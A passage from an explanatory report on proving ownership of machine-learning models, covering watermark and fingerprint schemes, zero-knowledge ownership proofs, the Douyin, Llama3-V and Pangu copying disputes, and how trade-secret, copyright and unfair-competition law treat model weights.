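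The scheme doesn't show whose mark came first, either. When Shao and colleagues trained a second mark into an image classifier that already had one, 89.9% of the owner's bits and 81.5% of the new bits matched. Both marks would pass, so the researchers recommend registering the mark and the model with a timestamp.

### Proving a match without revealing the key

A zero-knowledge proof lets a claimant prove the result of a computation on secret data without revealing the data, so the key stays secret even from the judge. The claimant could prove, for example, that they know 100 triggers that match their dated commitments, and that the model gives the chosen labels for at least 95 of them.

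Adi and colleagues sketched such a protocol in 2018. Somebody has to look at the trigger images to confirm that their labels are wrong, so the owner commits to about twice as many triggers as the scheme will use. A hash of the commitments determines which half to reveal. If many of the labels were correct, some of those would almost certainly be in the revealed half. The other half stays secret for the zero-knowledge proof. They left an efficient version as an open problem.

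Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, built a working system for a different kind of mark, a 32-bit message that the owner trains into the network's internal activity. The proof covers running the secret triggers through the network as far as the marked layer, extracting the bits and comparing them with the secret message. The model's weights are public. Sheybani and colleagues measured these costs on a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory:

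| | Digit classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One-time setup | 68 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Making the proof | 45 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Checking the proof | 29 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Size of the proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| File needed to make the proof | 280 MB | 117 MB |
| File needed to check it | 16 MB | 35 KB |

These are small networks with the mark in the first hidden layer. A deeper mark would take longer to prove. The system also needs a trusted party to run the setup, because anyone who kept the secret numbers from that step could fake proofs.

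The ownership proof keeps the trigger secret, but the person checking it needs the suspect model's weights. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) therefore overstates the proof's privacy when it says that the proof reveals nothing about the trigger or the model beyond the validity of the claim. An owner who can reach the suspect model only through an online service can't supply the weights.

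Sheybani and colleagues also assume that the claimant follows the protocol honestly. The triggers, the message and the matrix that extracts the message are all secret inputs, and the published procedure doesn't check them against an earlier commitment. A dishonest claimant could fit a key to someone else's public weights, much as Fan and colleagues did for Uchida's scheme, and then give a valid proof that the key matches. The judge would be worse off than in an ordinary check, because the suspicious key would stay hidden. Adi and colleagues' sketch avoids this problem by including the commitments in the proof.

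A zero-knowledge version of the null-embedding check would take much longer, because the proof has to cover the whole network. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports about 15 seconds to prove that a small image classifier processed one video frame correctly. At that speed, a check on 1,000 images would take about eight hours, because each image needs two proofs, one with the pattern and one with its inverse. The claimant would also have to prove that the secret pattern came from a valid signature.

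A proof of how a model was trained would reveal more about its history, but it takes far longer to produce. *PoLO* (2025) reports that one earlier method takes around 15 minutes per training iteration for a modest network. At that rate, a thousand iterations would take more than ten days, and ordinary training runs are usually much longer.

### What a proof for null embedding would need

Li and colleagues don't prove a comparable theorem for null embedding. They use standard cryptography to link the owner's signature to the pattern, which helps establish whose key it is. Their evidence that a thief can't add a second mark is experimental.

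A theorem couldn't rule out a model with two marks, because an owner can train several into it from the start. It also couldn't rule out that a thief with enough data could train a new model from scratch. At most, it could show that adding a mark to a stolen model takes about as long as training a new model. Adi and colleagues had to assume something similar about removing a mark.

Even that may be false for some of the models Li and colleagues tested. At the success rate inferred earlier for piracy attempts on traffic-sign models, a thief who can keep trying would need at most about 33 attempts on average, or roughly a third of the work of training the original model.

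## What evidence has been used in real disputes over copied models

No publicly reported dispute appears to have depended on a watermark that an owner deliberately trained into a model, and none is known to have involved null embedding. Accusers have instead compared the two models' internal structure, outputs or mistakes, much as fingerprinting does. Of the three best-documented disputes, one went through two Chinese courts, one ended in an apology, and one went no further than an accusation and a denial.

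### Douyin's manga filter

On 15 June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched a filter that redraws users' faces as manga characters in real time. Seven weeks later a rival camera app, B612, launched a filter that produced very similar results. Douyin sued B612's operator, Yiruike, alleging that it had copied the structure and parameters of Douyin's model, and asked for more than 5 million yuan.

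Zhong Lun's *人工智能3.0* (2025), a law firm collection, reviews Douyin's evidence. Douyin first showed how much work it had put into building the model. It had hired artists to redraw more than 50,000 portrait photographs in the chosen style, then used the pairs of photographs and drawings to train a modified version of CycleGAN, an openly published network design that converts one kind of picture into another. Where the model's output was poor, the artists corrected the pictures by hand and the developers retrained the model.

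To show copying, Douyin relied on three kinds of evidence:

- **Outputs.** The two apps gave similar results for the same photographs, while other companies' cartoon filters gave clearly different ones.
- **Internal comparison.** According to an expert opinion, Douyin's model differed markedly in structure from other networks of its type, but the two companies' models were basically identical apart from details that hardly affected the output. The expert thought it unlikely that both companies had arrived at such similar designs independently.
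- **Access.** Douyin's model ran on users' phones, and a skilled person could extract it from the app and decrypt it.

Yiruike argued that Douyin's model came from open-source work and that Douyin had trained it on unlawfully obtained photographs. The courts rejected both defences for lack of evidence. Yiruike also failed to produce adequate records of developing its own model, which probably hurt its case more.

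National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court upheld the judgment against Yiruike on 31 March 2025. China's Supreme People's Court later chose the case as a model for other courts. According to its summary, translated in National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), it was "highly probable" that Yiruike had directly used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model, given the likelihood that it had access to them, the comparison of the models and the lack of evidence of independent development.

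The finding is more convincing for the structure than for the weights. *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数* (廖 [Liao], 2026), a law journal article on protecting model parameters as property, points out that the "parameters" listed by the court included filter sizes, numbers of channels and the step by which a filter slides across the image. Developers choose these settings before training, so two models can share all of them and still have completely different weights. Two teams that started from CycleGAN would share many of them even if neither copied the other. The expert's evidence is stronger where both models departed from published designs in the same way.

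Liao also cites technical commentators who suspect that Yiruike trained its own model on the filter's outputs instead of copying the weights. Outputs alone wouldn't reveal the model's filter sizes, so the matching structure counts against this theory. But Yiruike could have extracted the structure from the app and then trained new weights to fit it.

A watermark might have helped to settle that question. If Douyin had trained a message into the weights with Uchida and colleagues' method, the message would probably have survived in a copied file, whereas freshly trained weights should have given a random string. Null embedding, at least in its published form, wouldn't have worked because it needs a model that returns labels, and the filter returns a picture.

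### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

In late May 2024, a team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. A user called pzc163 then accused the team of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-source model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The accusation appeared in *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

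pzc163 reported that the two projects had the same structure and nearly the same code, with some variables renamed. They also shared a tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for the model, including special symbols that the MiniCPM team had newly defined. Llama3-V's developers replied that their tokenizer came from an earlier model, MiniCPM-V-2. But the two tokenizer files were of different sizes, and MiniCPM-V-2 had come out before Llama 3, the Meta model whose tokenizer both disputed projects had extended.

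Shared code and a shared tokenizer don't prove that the weights are the same, since anyone can download both and train a new model with them. The MiniCPM team therefore loaded Llama3-V's weights into their own program, which ran correctly after they changed the parameter names.

They then tested whether Llama3-V shared an unannounced ability of their own model, which could read characters from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese texts from the Warring States period (475–221 BC). Llama3-V could read them too. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that the team had spent months scanning and labelling the characters by hand and hadn't published the data.

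Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave exactly the same answer on 87% of 1,000 images of these characters. The team also tested other models built on Llama 3, and no other pair gave any matching answers. Llama3-V made 236 mistakes and MiniCPM made 194, and both were wrong on 182 images.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because any model trained on the same characters would be trained to give the same correct readings. Identical wrong readings are stronger evidence than errors on the same image, since two independent models might both fail on characters that are hard to read. The number of identical wrong readings can be estimated from the published figures. Of 1,000 images, one model misread 236, the other misread 194, and both misread 182. At least one model was therefore wrong on 236 + 194 − 182 = 248 images, and both were right on 752. Since they agreed on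 about 870, they gave the same wrong reading on roughly 118. Some characters look alike, so a few of these matches could have arisen independently, but 118 is a large number to explain that way.

The other models are a weak control, because they apparently couldn't read the script at all. A better control would be an independent model trained on different photographs of the same characters. Still, an innocent explanation is unlikely because the training data was secret. The two models also made identical errors in a second unannounced feature, which operated web pages.

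The MiniCPM team also added random noise to their own model's weights, following another user's instructions, and the noisy version behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V on the bamboo test. This suggested that Llama3-V might be a copy of their model with noise added.

Llama3-V's Hugging Face page disappeared during the dispute. The MiniCPM team uploaded a copy of the weights elsewhere and noted that several thousand people had already downloaded the model, so others could check the results against independent copies.

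Two of the developers admitted that "our architecture is very similar", according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. In the apology quoted in Pandaily's *Stanford AI Project Authors Apologize for Plagiarizing Chinese Large Model*, they say they had mainly helped a third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, promote the model and hadn't known about the earlier work. They took responsibility for failing to check that the model was original, and they removed it.

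The bamboo characters worked like an unplanned trigger set. They were as secret as a good key, and they had an advantage over deliberately mislabelled pictures because reading them was a real skill that had taken months of work to create. But nobody had registered them in advance, so the claim that the data was secret depended on the accuser's word. A commitment to a sample of the images and labels, dated before the model's release, would have removed most of that doubt.

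### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei published the weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. On 4 July an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted an analysis accusing Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's openly available Qwen 2.5 14B. The analysis's central claim was an "extraordinary correlation" between the two models, as quoted in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), a Reuters report in The Star.

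HonestAGI compared the distributions of attention parameters in Pangu and a Qwen model, and Zhang (2025) gives the correlation as 0.927. Attention parameters are the weights that control how much each part of a text influences the processing of the others. Pangu has 72 billion parameters, about five times as many as the Qwen model, but the difference in size doesn't rule out derivation. Pangu is a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each word, and developers can build such a model by duplicating parts of a smaller one and training it further.

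A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of measurements rise and fall together perfectly. HonestAGI's figure of 0.927 is close to that, but it means little without the scores of independent models for comparison. If a measurement tends to change steadily from a network's first layer to its last, for example, two unrelated networks can correlate strongly because both follow that trend. The figure would be good evidence of copying if hundreds of independent pairs had all scored below 0.5, and almost worthless if many had scored above 0.9.

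HonestAGI also found a copyright notice for Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code. This shows that Huawei reused some code, but it is weak evidence that Huawei copied the weights. Many open-source licences, including the Apache licence that covers Qwen 2.5 14B, require developers to keep such notices when they reuse code.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not continued training another company's model. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab also said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards.

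HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy still available. A former employee also claimed that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen, according to a news summary in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). No court or independent audit appears to have settled the dispute.

Training records could show fairly directly whether a model was trained from scratch or began as Qwen. The earliest saved versions of a model trained from scratch should perform very badly, while a model that began as Qwen should perform well almost immediately. An auditor could test a model's early versions and compare their dates with the computing logs, although a determined developer might fake them, as the earlier discussion of proof-of-learning showed.

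If Alibaba had registered a watermark in Qwen before releasing the model, it would have been better evidence than the correlation. Finding that watermark in Pangu would have been strong evidence that Pangu contained Qwen's weights, though not finding it would have proved much less.

### How the law protects weights

Trade-secret law may protect a model that its developer keeps private. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that has value because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive has similar conditions. Both generally allow reverse engineering, or taking apart a lawfully acquired product to learn how it works, though a contract may forbid it.

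Chinese law has a similar exception, which probably explains why Douyin didn't sue for trade secret theft. Douyin had sent the model to every user's phone, and there was no evidence that Yiruike had obtained it from an employee or by other unlawful means. Zhong Lun thinks the most plausible explanation is that Yiruike extracted the model from the app, and that a court might have treated this as lawful reverse engineering.

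A trade secret can include parts that aren't new. 吴 and 郑 (Wu and Zheng, 2026), in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, discuss a Shenzhen case over a recommendation algorithm and conclude that an algorithm built on an existing model can be a trade secret. In a biotechnology case from the same list as Douyin's, the Supreme People's Court protected a complete production process even though some of its steps were publicly known. The same reasoning could help a developer who fine-tuned an open model in private.

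Copyright fits model weights poorly because it protects human expression, and a training program calculates the weights automatically. In March 2025, a US federal appeals court ruling on a computer-generated picture confirmed that American copyright requires a human author. No similarly clear ruling exists on weights, and a developer could argue that choosing the data and directing the training were creative acts. Liao rejects that argument because the developer can't control which numbers come out. Zhong Lun sees a somewhat better case for protecting the network's structure, which people design and write down as code.

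The Douyin case did not settle whether copyright protects a model. According to Zhong Lun, Douyin claimed copyright only in the manga pictures, the first court rejected that claim, and neither side appealed that ruling. National Law Review's report that the appeal court refused copyright protection for the model therefore seems mistaken.

Douyin won under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that applies to conduct the more specific rules don't cover. The court relied on Douyin's investment in the model, direct competition between the two apps, breach of the industry's business ethics, and harm to Douyin and to the market.

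This route is flexible, but Liao argues that it sometimes gives developers too little protection, because it may not cover a researcher or hacker who publishes stolen weights without competing with their owner. Liao also argues that it can give them too much, because it has no time limit and no built-in exception for safety research. Liao proposes a separate ten-year right in weights, with exceptions for research, evaluation and safety testing. The right would cover taking and using the weights themselves but not training another model on the original model's outputs.

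The United States has no close equivalent to Article 2. State laws allow some claims for unfair competition, but federal copyright law overrides many of them. In the European Union, the rules differ by country.

A contract can forbid a customer from copying, reselling or extracting a model, even if the weights have no other legal protection. But it generally binds only the people who agreed to it. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within a week. A licence would have given Meta a claim against a researcher who broke its terms, but not necessarily against strangers who downloaded the leaked file.

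### What a court asks of a technical test

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough to be heard. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow, the judge may consider whether anyone can test the method and has done so, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also requires the expert to have applied the method reliably to the facts. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the evidence to show that it more likely than not meets these requirements.

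The Daubert questions are a flexible guide, so a judge can admit evidence from a method without a precise error rate. The other side can then challenge the method in cross-examination. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, decides how much weight the evidence deserves.

German courts usually appoint an expert themselves, which makes it less likely that each side will present a test tuned to favour it. Even a neutral expert needs to know how often the test is wrong.

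The null-embedding check would do well on some of the Daubert questions. The judge's expert can regenerate the pattern from the signature, run the same images and get the same scores, and another laboratory can repeat the procedure. The check's error rates are less well established, because the published false-positive tests cover only a few networks. There is also no agreed standard for setting the threshold or preparing the images, and the Delft results suggest that both can change the result of the check.

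Before testing the suspect model, an expert would need to write down the procedure, including the threshold, the test images, any scaling of pixel values and what counts as a failed query. The expert should also run the same procedure on independent models for the same task and disclose all the results. Otherwise a claimant could try several versions of the test and present only the one that worked.

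In the Douyin case, a few competing filters served as a rough control, and the expert appears to have judged coincidence unlikely without measuring its rate. The court didn't need a precise probability because it also had evidence of access, and Yiruike had no good account of its own development. HonestAGI had no such supporting evidence, so its case depended much more on its statistical test, whose error rate was unknown.

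### The same problem in a language-model test

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* presents a recent method for language models that gives a court a count instead of a vague comparison of writing style. The owner takes multiple-choice questions and searches for a short piece of text that, when placed before a question, makes the owner's model switch to a chosen answer it would normally be unlikely to give. An examiner sends 20 of these altered questions to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the chosen answer. Models derived from the original should do so more often than independent models.

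The method scored a randomly chosen derived model higher than a randomly chosen independent one about 98.6% of the time, averaged over four protected models. For three of the four, every derived model scored higher than every independent one.

But each protected model had only 8 to 11 independent models for comparison. Even if none of them had triggered a false accusation, the 95% upper bound on the false-accusation rate would be between 24% and 31%, assuming they were a random sample. The result is promising as research, but few judges would want to decide a case on it alone. A good ranking also doesn't establish which threshold a court should use. The paper sensibly recommends fixing the threshold in advance and, where possible, calibrating it on models known not to derive from the original.

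Its mathematical guarantee doesn't solve the problem either. The probability of a wrong verdict is at most

e^(−ng²/2),

where n is the number of questions and g is the guaranteed gap between the expected scores of derived and independent models. With 20 questions and a gap of 0.5, the bound is about 8%. With 56 questions it falls to 0.1%. However, the calculation assumes that the answers are independent of one another, and nobody knows the true gap for a suspect model whose history is in dispute. The experiments also found that making the altered questions more forceful can cause independent models to give the chosen answers too.

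### What a match adds and what needs documents

A watermark match can support a case under any of these laws, but it proves a different part of each one.

| Legal route | What a match can help to show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The defendant's model contains or derives from the claimant's | The claimant kept the weights secret, and the defendant obtained or used them improperly |
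| Copyright | The defendant copied the weights | The law protects the weights, and the claimant owns the rights |
| Unfair competition in China | The defendant used the claimant's model | The claimant invested in it, the two firms compete, and the use was unfair and harmful |
| Contract | The model came from a particular customer's copy, if each copy carries its own mark | The customer agreed to the terms and broke them |

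Evidence of access often comes from ordinary personnel records. In the Shenzhen algorithm case, the two companies' research teams shared members, so the court could see an obvious way for the information to have passed between them.

Such records added much to the evidence in another case on the Supreme People's Court's list, about industrial compressors. Two employees had founded a competing company while still working for the claimant, and held their shares through their spouses. The court had evidence from market regulators and the police, and the competitor's 2011 promise to stop using the claimant's secrets. The technical evidence also helped, because the competitor couldn't explain why its product codes followed the claimant's naming system, and reverse engineering gave matching performance data. The court awarded more than 166 million yuan.

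A model's owner can easily keep comparable records. Download logs show who had the weights and when. Employment contracts show who owns work done on the job, and training logs and intermediate versions show how the model developed. Yiruike's case showed that an accused developer needs much the same records.

Licences matter most when the original model is public. By late 2025, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 derivatives, according to figures cited by Liao. A perfect match with one of these models could mean only that the defendant used it as the licence allows. The claimant would still have to identify a licence term that the defendant broke, such as a requirement to keep the copyright notice.
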